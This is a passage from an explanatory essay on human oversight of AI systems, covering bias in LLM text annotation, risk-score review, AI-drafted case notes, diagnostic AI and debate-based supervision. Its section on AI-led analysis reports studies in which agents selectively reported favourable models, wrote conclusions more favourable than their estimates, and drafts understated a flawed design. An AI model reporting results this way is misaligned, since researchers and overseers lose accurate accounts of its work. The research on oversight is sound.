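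The risk also depended on the task, from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for political ideology with some models. Accuracy was a poor guide to the risk. On one task, a model scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling quality but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk was also no lower on tasks where people agreed well with each other.

Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound, because two analyses can give nearly the same estimate and still fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Error rates were highest near that threshold. But even when GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

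Baumann and colleagues use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended them. A dishonest researcher could often produce a false finding this way, because for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt showed a statistically significant one. A supervisor should therefore ask for a list of every combination the team tried, and preferably have the team choose one before it sees any results.

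### Labelling after seeing the model's suggestion

Having people review each label that a language model suggests can make the labels look better than they are. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions of health and vaccination in New York, and there were 20 possible labels. Some annotators worked alone and others saw suggestions from a language model. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

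The annotators' majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions. Telling them on screen that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident.

GPT-4's suggestions also changed what a researcher would have concluded. Without them, annotators found four excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest personal motivation. With the suggestions they found 19, and this motivation tied for second most common.

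Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 at 0.47 out of 1 against the independent human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A team that validates a model against such labels is therefore partly comparing the model with itself. Agreement between annotators becomes misleading too, since they may agree only because they saw the same suggestion.

The experiment had no expert answers for comparison, so some suggestions may have been better than the crowdworkers' own choices. Experts might also resist suggestions more than crowdworkers do. Still, the remedy takes little effort, since the software only has to hide the model's label until the expert has entered her own.

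### From the codebook to a corrected estimate

The work starts with a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules and examples for borderline cases. For the council survey, one rule might be that irony counts as distrust but a complaint about one missed bin collection doesn't. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) calls the codebook the main way to control the quality of a model's labels. It cites earlier research in which giving a model the full codebook, instead of just the category's name, materially changed how valid its labels were.

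Two experts should then label the same 50 or so answers separately, discuss their disagreements and revise the codebook. Answers that several models label differently are especially useful, because they tend to be the ones the codebook doesn't cover. If the experts still disagree often after a revision or two, the category may be too vague to measure, and statistical corrections can't fix that.

Next, the experts label a fresh random sample, and the researcher reports how well they agree. She can then use a method that Egami and colleagues call design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces each label with

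corrected label = model label + (R/p) × (expert label − model label).

R is 1 if an expert labelled the answer and 0 otherwise. The chance that the answer had of entering the sample is p, which the researcher knows because she drew the sample herself. If the experts label 100 of the 1,000 tenants and 100 of the 1,000 homeowners, p is 0.1, and the possible results are:

| Answer | Model label | Expert label | Corrected label |
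|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sample | 0 or 1 | None | Same as the model's |
| In the sample, both agree | 0 or 1 | Same | Same as the model's |
| In the sample, model missed distrust | 0 | 1 | 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 |
| In the sample, model saw distrust that wasn't there | 1 | 0 | 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 |

A label of 10 stands for this miss and about nine similar ones among the answers that no expert read, so it makes no sense for a single answer. The model labelled 180 tenants as distrustful, and the experts would on average find six misses among the 100 tenants whose answers they read, so the corrected total is 180 + 6 × 10 = 240, or 24%. For homeowners it is 190 + 1 × 10 = 200, or 20%, so the tenants are again the more distrustful group.

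These round numbers make the corrected estimate look more certain than it is, because in a real study the experts might find four misses or eight. The 95% interval for the four-point difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, compared with about −7 to 15 using the 200 expert labels alone. The model's labels therefore make the estimate much more precise, but the researcher still can't be sure that tenants are more distrustful unless the experts label about half of all the answers.

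Egami and colleagues replace the raw model label with a prediction that also uses other information about the text, which can narrow the interval further. The correction works no matter how biased the model is, as long as p is known and above zero for every text. It also assumes that the expert labels are right and that the whole collection is available from the start.

Researchers can easily break the rule about p by having experts check only the answers that the model flagged. The answers it missed then have no chance of entering the sample, and nothing corrects for them. Even an ordinary random sample finds few misses. In an example from *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a category covers 13% of postings and the model misses 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 misses.

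The researcher can improve on this by sampling some texts more heavily. She could have the experts label every answer on which two models disagree (p = 1) and a random 5% of the rest (p = 0.05). This helps if most of the errors are in the first group, but each error found in the second counts twenty times, so a few of them can change the result substantially.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) puts the usual expert-labelled sample at 5% to 10% of the collection. In the council example, 10% was too little because the difference was small and the collection had only 2,000 answers. The researcher should calculate the sample size from the smallest difference she needs to detect.

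Baumann and colleagues are more sceptical of such corrections. In their tests, the corrections reduced false findings but made researchers miss up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than simply mixing human and model labels did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no model led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. Egami and colleagues studied how US legislators' party, chamber and ideology were related to whether the bills they proposed concerned the economy. The corrected estimates had errors 14% smaller than estimates from expert labels alone, and the advantage grew as the model's labels improved. It probably makes sense to use the correction when a model does well on the task and to rely on the experts' labels otherwise. The team should set the rule for choosing before it sees either result.

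### What the researcher has to know

These steps require three kinds of knowledge, and lacking any one of them can spoil the result without any obvious sign.

| Knowledge of | The supervisor can | Typical mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | Write rules for borderline cases and apply them consistently | The model and the experts measure different things |
| Sampling | Draw a sample in which every text has a known chance of selection | Experts check only what the model flagged |
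| Measurement | Compare error rates between groups and correct the estimate | A label accuracy of 96.5% passes as proof that the finding is right |

A sociologist who knows how tenants talk about the council may never have calculated a sampling probability, so they can share the work with a statistician, who may in turn miss the tenants' irony. The guide to text annotation demonstrates two software packages that do the arithmetic, but the software can't detect whether someone quietly replaced difficult texts in the sample with easier ones.

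An employer can test all three kinds of knowledge with one exercise. The candidate gets 2,000 texts with model labels and may ask for expert labels on 200 of them. The assessor already has expert labels for all 2,000. To pass, the candidate has to draw a valid sample, report an interval that reflects the uncertainty, and say whether the model's errors differ between the groups.

### AI that runs the whole analysis

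AI agents can now also choose the statistical method, write the code and draft the conclusions. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (June 2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published findings. Teams without AI succeeded in 94% of cases, teams assisted by ChatGPT in 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead in 37%. The assisted teams found significantly fewer major coding errors than the teams without AI.

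The 37% figure is already out of date. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex reproduce a large share of findings, far more than earlier systems did. But a supervisor can check a reproduction against the published number, whereas a new question has no such number and may have several defensible analyses.

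In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and questions but opposite beliefs, for instance about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two sides' results were almost identical at first but diverged as the agents went on. When a simple model showed a negative effect, an agent with anti-immigration beliefs accepted it as a finding, while one with pro-immigration beliefs attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

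Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field then read summaries of 40 of these analyses, with about as much detail as a published paper gives. For 31 of them, most reviewers found no major error, although they often disagreed with one another. They had little chance of noticing the bias, since each choice was reasonable and the summary didn't include the 99 unreported models. A supervisor therefore needs the agent's full log and the skill to see where the agent changed its approach after an unwelcome result.

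Running the analysis several times also helps, preferably with different models. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a $1,558 experiment in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses about the stock market on one dataset and disagreed about as much as human teams had. Much of the variation was between models, so repeating the analysis with a single model would make the result look more certain than it is.

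The supervisor also has to compare the agent's written conclusions with its numerical results. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to choose the defensible result that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions became much more favourable, which someone who read only the tables would have missed.

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a form of supervision in which a person had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. Fixed code handled the data and the estimates. With these controls, 16 of 100 runs had a critical failure, compared with 72 of 100 when the AI system did everything. In a smaller test with 20 runs per condition, the failure rate was 20% with both controls, 35% without the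 human approvals, 45% without the fixed code and 70% without either.

A run also counted as a success if the person refused to approve it, so the 16% does not mean that a research institute can expect 84 publishable papers from 100 runs. In one such run, the AI system tried to estimate how rural health insurance in China affected inflammation. The insured and uninsured groups were already following different trends before the insurance began, so comparing them could not isolate its effect. Early drafts understated this problem, and the person in charge declined to publish. That refusal was worthwhile because it prevented a false claim. Zhu and colleagues also didn't measure how closely the people at the approval points read what they approved.

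### Call screeners and wrong risk scores

In an older study from social services, supervisors corrected a system's errors in real decisions. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for each reported family, which a statistical model calculated from county records. Staff decided which reports to investigate, but if the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was 18 or higher, they needed a manager's approval to skip the investigation.

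A software fault then fed wrong data into some of the scores, for example by returning zeros for information that was in the records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done up to the end of 2017. Most of the errors were small.

Staff investigated 66% of the families that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the staff had been right to worry.

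Below the highest scores, staff showed no clear sign of discounting scores that were too high. This matters because unnecessary investigations burden families. The figures also aren't true hit rates, since even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate of risk.

The staff had information that the score didn't reflect. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these the likely reasons for the result but couldn't test them separately. They ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. A county could find out by having new staff screen past calls without scores during their training.

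The staff corrected individual cases without needing to recognise that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, but they also warn that staff might then trust the display and stop opening the records.

### AI-written case notes

Social workers in Britain now supervise AI systems that record their conversations with families and draft the case notes. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the campaigning charity CARE, 85 local authorities use such tools in social care. The main evidence comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish authorities between spring and autumn 2025 (described in CASCAIDr, 2026).

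Many of those interviewed valued the tools for saving them time and letting them attend more to the person in front of them. But the institute warned of a "great risk" of wrong information entering care records, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). CARE mentions incorrect warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning could influence decisions about a family for years, and a later reader would have no reason to doubt it.

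The study relied on interviews, so it can't show how often the notes are wrong or how many errors social workers catch. The councils' own evaluations don't fill this gap because they put efficiency first, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026). Eichler also reports that views varied widely on how accurate the tools are and who is responsible for oversight. Yet social workers carry full responsibility for the notes with little training, and Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* warns that they could face professional or legal consequences.

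The social worker who was in the room is best placed to check an AI-drafted note. Suppose a tired father says that his toddler will be the death of him, and the draft records thoughts of suicide. The social worker heard him laugh, but a manager who reads only the note can't know that, however experienced. Because her memory of the meeting will fade, the social worker should check the draft the same day, starting with statements about self-harm, violence, medicines and who said what.

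An authority that wants to know how often its approved notes contain errors could have a colleague compare a random sample of them with the recordings, if the law allows it to keep the recordings that long. As with the prescription renewals in Utah, a small sample without errors proves little. The authority would need to check several hundred notes to rule out invented warnings in 1% of all approved notes.

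### When discretion brings its own bias

The freedom to override a system also lets supervisors act on their prejudices. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap between Black and white defendants widened after judges began receiving risk scores. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black, and judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely.

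Allegheny County's figures don't show this pattern. After the county introduced the tool, staff investigated slightly fewer reports about Black children and slightly more about white children. Among families whose correct score called for mandatory investigation, the investigation rate didn't vary with neighbourhood poverty. These averages cover the whole hotline, though, and could hide biased decisions by individual staff.

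Researchers have the same freedom and can misuse it without noticing. Miao and colleagues modelled their immigration experiment on a study of 42 human research teams. In that study, teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for the welfare state, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Similarly, a social worker who has made up her mind about a father may edit a draft note to fit her opinion, even if the draft was accurate.

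Discretion seems most useful when the supervisor has specific evidence that the system lacks, such as a remark in the call or an entry in the records. It is more dangerous when she has only a general impression of the family. An agency can ask staff to name their evidence in one short sentence whenever they override a score. It can also accept "not sure, please look again" so that the form doesn't discourage them from objecting.

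The agency should also compare override rates between groups of families. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, it needs about 350 recommendations for each group. A busy hotline can collect that many within months, but a single worker may take years. The agency therefore needs another way to check individual workers, such as the test with renamed files described earlier.

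## Supervising a system that is more accurate than its supervisor

When an AI system is right more often than its supervisor, the supervisor's corrections can make its results worse. This depends largely on how many correct outputs the supervisor changes by mistake.

Some AI systems are already more accurate than the people who might supervise them, at least in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases.

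*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the simulation works. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system then asks questions and orders tests, and a language model that holds the full case file reveals only what they ask for. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitizer. A model working without these roles identified the patient's antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO first asked about hand sanitizer, and a blood test confirmed the answer.

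The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because generalists would normally refer such patients to specialists, and the study included no specialist teams. All the patients in the hard cases were ill, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people. Still, a hospital that bought such a system would probably ask generalists like these to supervise it.

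### When the supervisor and the system disagree

On the hard cases, a supervisor who disagreed with the system would usually be wrong. If their mistakes were independent, only the system would be right in 53% of cases and only the supervisor in 6%, so when exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten.

A doctor can often check a diagnosis that she couldn't have made. A generalist who would never have thought of hand sanitizer poisoning can still see whether the blood test supports it, so she may catch far more of the system's errors than you would expect from her own score of 36%. Finding the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one is harder, because a test that rules out one disease may leave twenty others possible.

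### When corrections raise accuracy

Four numbers determine whether the supervisor helps. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *h* her hit rate, *f* her false-alarm rate, and *r* the chance that her correction of a wrong output is right. Assume for now that overriding a correct output always makes it wrong. The accuracy of the two together is then

joint accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)hr.

The first term counts the correct outputs that she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that she catches and puts right. Compared with the system alone, she loses *af* and gains (1 − *a*)*hr*. Supervision therefore raises accuracy only if

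(1 − a)hr > af.

Suppose she catches 70% of the errors, corrects 80% of those properly, and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs.

| System alone | With the supervisor | Highest false-alarm rate at which she still helps |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 88% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 91% | 6.2% |
| 95% | 93% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.6% |

With the same skill, the same person improves a system that is 83% accurate and worsens one that is 95% accurate. She improves accuracy only when the system is less than about 92% accurate, because it then makes enough errors for her to correct more than she introduces.

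The supervisor's ability to find the right answer matters too. If only 30% of her corrections were right, which seems possible on cases as hard as Microsoft's, she would lower even the 83% system's accuracy, to 82%. She would do better to flag the error and send the case to a specialist.

An organisation can use seeded errors to measure a supervisor's hit rate, her false-alarm rate and how many of her corrections are right. But it needs a larger test to show that she rarely overrides correct outputs. To be reasonably sure that her false-alarm rate is below 3%, the organisation would have to see her review about 100 correct outputs without overriding any. For a system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to do this for more than 500.

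### Harm, shared mistakes and values

The formula treats every needless change as an error, which is often too strict. Suppose 96% of the drafts in the invented clinic contain no serious error. The doctor there changes 15% of the sound drafts. If each needless change introduced a serious error, accuracy would fall from 96% to 84%. If only one in ten did, accuracy would rise to about 97%. The clinic should therefore have a colleague read some of her needless changes and judge whether any would harm a patient.

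The formula also counts all errors equally. Out of 1,000 outputs from the 95% accurate system, the supervisor in the table corrects 28 errors and introduces about 48. Her supervision is still worthwhile if the average error she corrects would have done at least 1.7 times as much harm as the average error she introduces, which may be the case if she corrects missed blood clots and introduces unnecessary scans.

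Supervision is less effective when the supervisor and the system make the same mistakes. As a system improves, developers probably remove the obvious errors first, and those that remain may be the hardest for people to see. If the share of errors the supervisor catches fell from 70% to 30% as a result, her supervision would lower the system's accuracy from 95% to 91%, instead of to 93%.

Finally, the calculation works only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a patient has a blood clot. Whether an 88-year-old should take a drug that prevents clots but causes bleeding depends partly on what that patient wants.

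### What experiments on people working with AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

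The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design and equally accurate AI for three tasks. The table shows two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
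| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The participants who judged hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

These experiments mostly predate current language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone, and its margin of error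 overlaps with the 2024 result. So newer AI systems haven't removed the problem, but it is unclear whether they have made it worse.

Both analyses use a demanding comparison, since a manager has to choose between a person and an AI system before knowing which will do better. Most participants in the 2024 experiments had no training in supervising AI, and nobody had selected them for their ability to leave correct answers alone. A well-chosen supervisor might do better, but even the experienced physicians in Google's simulation worsened more of the AI system's diagnoses than they improved.

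People can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis and then saw an AI system's suggestion. All of them became more accurate overall, but they corrected only 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses and sometimes abandoned correct ones. The AI system must also have been wrong in some of the cases they left uncorrected, so rejecting good advice doesn't explain all of the remaining errors.

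### Overriding only with evidence

An organisation could allow supervisors to override the system only if they can name a fact that counts against its output, and not just because they feel the answer looks odd. Such a fact could be a patient's remark about a blood thinner or a test result that the proposed diagnosis can't explain.

Suppose this rule cuts the supervisor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, but also cuts her hit rate from 70% to 50% because she can't always say what is wrong. She catches fewer errors, but patients are better protected because the accuracy of the 95% system rises to 96% under her supervision instead of falling to 93%.

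Experienced clinicians may object that their first sign of trouble is often a hunch. A hunch can be a good reason to examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and the rule should allow all of these. It only stops the supervisor from replacing the system's answer with her own before she has investigated. The extra tests cost money and can delay treatment, so a hospital should count how many turn out to be useful.

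The rule also works poorly if people look for evidence only after they have made up their minds. In a long medical record, a doctor can nearly always find something that seems to contradict a diagnosis she dislikes. Comparing her overrides with known outcomes would show whether the facts she names tend to matter.

### Help from AI critics and debates

A supervisor who can't judge an answer alone may be able to do so with help from another AI system. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Debate is meant to make false arguments easier to recognise by having the opposing system point out their weaknesses.

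*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few lay people know, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. One group of participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Another group questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the answers, and their accuracy didn't improve (51% before, 49% after).

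That second arrangement resembles ordinary supervision, in which the doctor reads the system's answer and the reasons it gives. Accuracy was higher with the debate, but 58% is only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. When several participants judged the same question and the researchers combined their weighted votes, accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. A hospital would hardly rely on 58% or 65% accuracy for a difficult diagnosis, though doctors know far more about medicine than these participants knew about mirror life.

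A single critic may be enough to help a weak judge assess a stronger model's work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The critic clearly helped in three of five combinations of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected hardly any more of the correct ones. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement.

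In the other two combinations, the critic didn't help and was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. With a critic, these judges also checked less for themselves and treated its opinion as testimony. Because there were only five combinations and the judges were AI models, this is at best a hypothesis about human supervisors, though a plausible one, since people also relax when someone else has already checked.

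A useful critic would give a doctor claims that she can verify, such as "this diagnosis doesn't explain the low sodium", rather than "I am 80% sure that this diagnosis is wrong". She can look up the sodium level in seconds, but the second claim gives her nothing to check. A hospital that uses a critic should also test its doctors with false criticisms, because a critic that raises imaginary problems could increase the doctors' false-alarm rate.

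Even if the critic is better than the doctor at finding errors, it shouldn't always overrule the first system, because the doctor can examine the patient, ask about hand sanitizer and discover facts that neither system has. Perhaps the critic should overrule the first system on problems that software can settle from the record alone.

### Auditing samples and outcomes

Supervisors could also work at the systemic layer of oversight, auditing the system's past work instead of correcting individual cases. An auditor who wrongly objects wastes an hour but doesn't change anyone's treatment, as a live reviewer might. Auditors can also review a sample of cases more carefully. Spending two minutes on each of 1,000 cases takes about 33 hours, which is enough time to spend 20 minutes on each of 100.

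Auditors who are less accurate than the system can't check its answers by comparing them with their own. They need independent evidence, such as biopsy results, surgical findings or the patient's condition three months later. Without such evidence, a hospital may not know that its system is more accurate than its doctors. Microsoft's study avoided this problem by using published cases whose final diagnosis was known.

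A correct diagnosis doesn't prove that the system worked safely. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined the steps AI systems took to reach a diagnosis. AI judges from three model families each found a potentially unsafe decision in most of the workups that ended in an acceptable diagnosis. The judges disagreed about how severe the potential harm was, so the final ratings relied on clinicians. An auditor who checked only the final diagnosis would approve many of these workups.

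A system's performance can also differ between steps of the same task. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in which models were good at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider. A hospital could let such a system suggest a diagnosis and still have a doctor decide which dangerous alternatives to rule out.

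One objection to audits is that they help only future patients. If auditors find in March that a patient was prescribed the wrong drug in January, the patient has already been taking it for two months. A hospital can reduce this harm by keeping live review for decisions that could kill or permanently injure someone, and auditing the rest.

### The case for ending case-by-case review

If review lowers accuracy and the errors it introduces are as harmful as those it removes, insisting on review harms patients. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on how people talk about AI, argues against double standards for functions that software may perform better and more safely than people. It recommends comparing the software alone, people alone and people with the software. A hospital that ran this comparison and found the software safest alone would need a good reason to keep having a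 doctor review its output.

Review also takes time from other patients. A generalist who spends two hours a day confirming correct diagnoses could instead see several more people who have no diagnosis.

There are good arguments against removing the human reviewer, though. High accuracy in a simulation doesn't establish high accuracy in a hospital, where many patients are healthy and records are incomplete. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026), which summarises a study in *Science*, recommends treating such models as adjuncts until researchers have tested them prospectively. A system can also deteriorate suddenly, and if nobody reads individual outputs, audits have to be frequent enough to reveal the decline. In the EU, removing the reviewer could make a decision fully automated and therefore subject to the restrictions in Article 22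 of the GDPR.

Doctors who no longer diagnose may be unable to take over when the software fails. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a conference where the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled a similar fear about keyhole surgery, that young surgeons wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He said the technology improved over 15 to 20 years until they rarely needed to. The comparison is encouraging, but for some of those years patients presumably depended on older surgeons who still had the skill. Hospitals would need a similar reserve of doctors who can diagnose without AI.

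Ending human review seems most defensible when a hospital has compared supervised and unsupervised accuracy on its own patients, learns of errors quickly, and can reverse them. Few medical uses meet all three conditions yet. Reducing review gradually, as Utah announced for prescription renewals, is sensible only if the organisation also measures how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Can a rule on oversight make things worse?

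Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't. Such a rule legitimises a flawed system. An agency can defend buying a risk score it should never have used by pointing to the caseworker who reviews it, then blame her when the score is wrong.

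Green proposed making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification. Gaube and colleagues, citing Green, note that oversight may not be humanly possible in some settings. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control.

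Oversight sometimes works, as it did at the Allegheny County hotline. Abolishing the rule wouldn't repair a flawed system, and it could leave a family with nobody to appeal to. These objections support oversight that someone has tested, which is close to what Green asks for, but not a rule that an agency can satisfy by putting a name on a form.

Green's argument was about flawed systems, but it applies in a different way to very accurate ones. A doctor's signature may reassure patients that a review made their diagnosis safer when it made the diagnosis slightly less reliable. A hospital that knows its reviews have this effect should tell its patients.

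### Should doctors keep treatment decisions?

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. In a commentary described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that doctors must still make the treatment decisions. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and no answer is correct for everyone. Clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals, so departing from the technically correct answer "is often good medicine".

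Someone then has to answer for that choice. Parsons and Rodman argue that a doctor who will be held accountable, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system "with nothing to lose". They add that the doctor's responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result.

Tanner reports that OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at managing cases in a Harvard-led study, so critics can answer that AI is becoming good at this too. But researchers can score such a test only after deciding what good management is, which Parsons and Rodman consider an open question. A high score shows that the model often chooses what experts would choose, which may not be what the patient would choose.

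Accountability alone also seems unlikely to improve decisions. The physicians who sent faulty drafts in Biro and colleagues' simulation would have been responsible for them in real life too. The values at stake are the patient's, and an AI system could ask her how much she fears a stroke compared with a bleed, possibly spending longer on the question than a doctor who has ten minutes.

Parsons and Rodman are probably right about hard choices between risks, where patients benefit from someone who knows them and will be there afterwards. Their argument is much weaker for routine decisions that nearly all patients and doctors agree on. It also counts against routine sign-off, since a doctor who approves 60 drafts in 90 minutes can hardly reason about each one.

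Experiments offer some support for dividing the work this way. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better than other combinations. They caution that the result is exploratory and may reflect other features of the experiments. A wrong diagnosis would also carry over into the treatment, so the doctor still needs enough diagnostic skill to notice when a patient doesn't respond as expected.

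### What the supervisor has to be good at

As the system improves, its supervisor needs less skill at producing the answer and more at the work around it. Each arrangement calls for different abilities, and an employer can test most of them:

| Arrangement | What the supervisor must do well | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Override only with evidence | Find facts the system lacked; leave correct outputs alone | Seeded errors among several hundred correct outputs |
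| AI critic | Verify each criticism before acting on it | A mixture of true and false criticisms |
| Audit | Draw a fair sample; judge the steps as well as the result | Past cases with known outcomes and planted unsafe steps |
| No case-by-case review | Notice a fall in accuracy and stop the system | Records with a planted decline |
| Doctor decides on treatment | Explain the risks and find out what the patient wants | Consultations with actors as patients |

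The hospital also has to know whether the supervisor and the system do better together than the system does alone. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. As EconoTimes describes it, the study will show whether the system or the physicians are more accurate, but not what happens when a physician reviews the system's work. The researchers could test this by giving some of the physicians MAI-DxO's assessment and recording each time they correct a wrong diagnosis or change a correct one to a wrong one.
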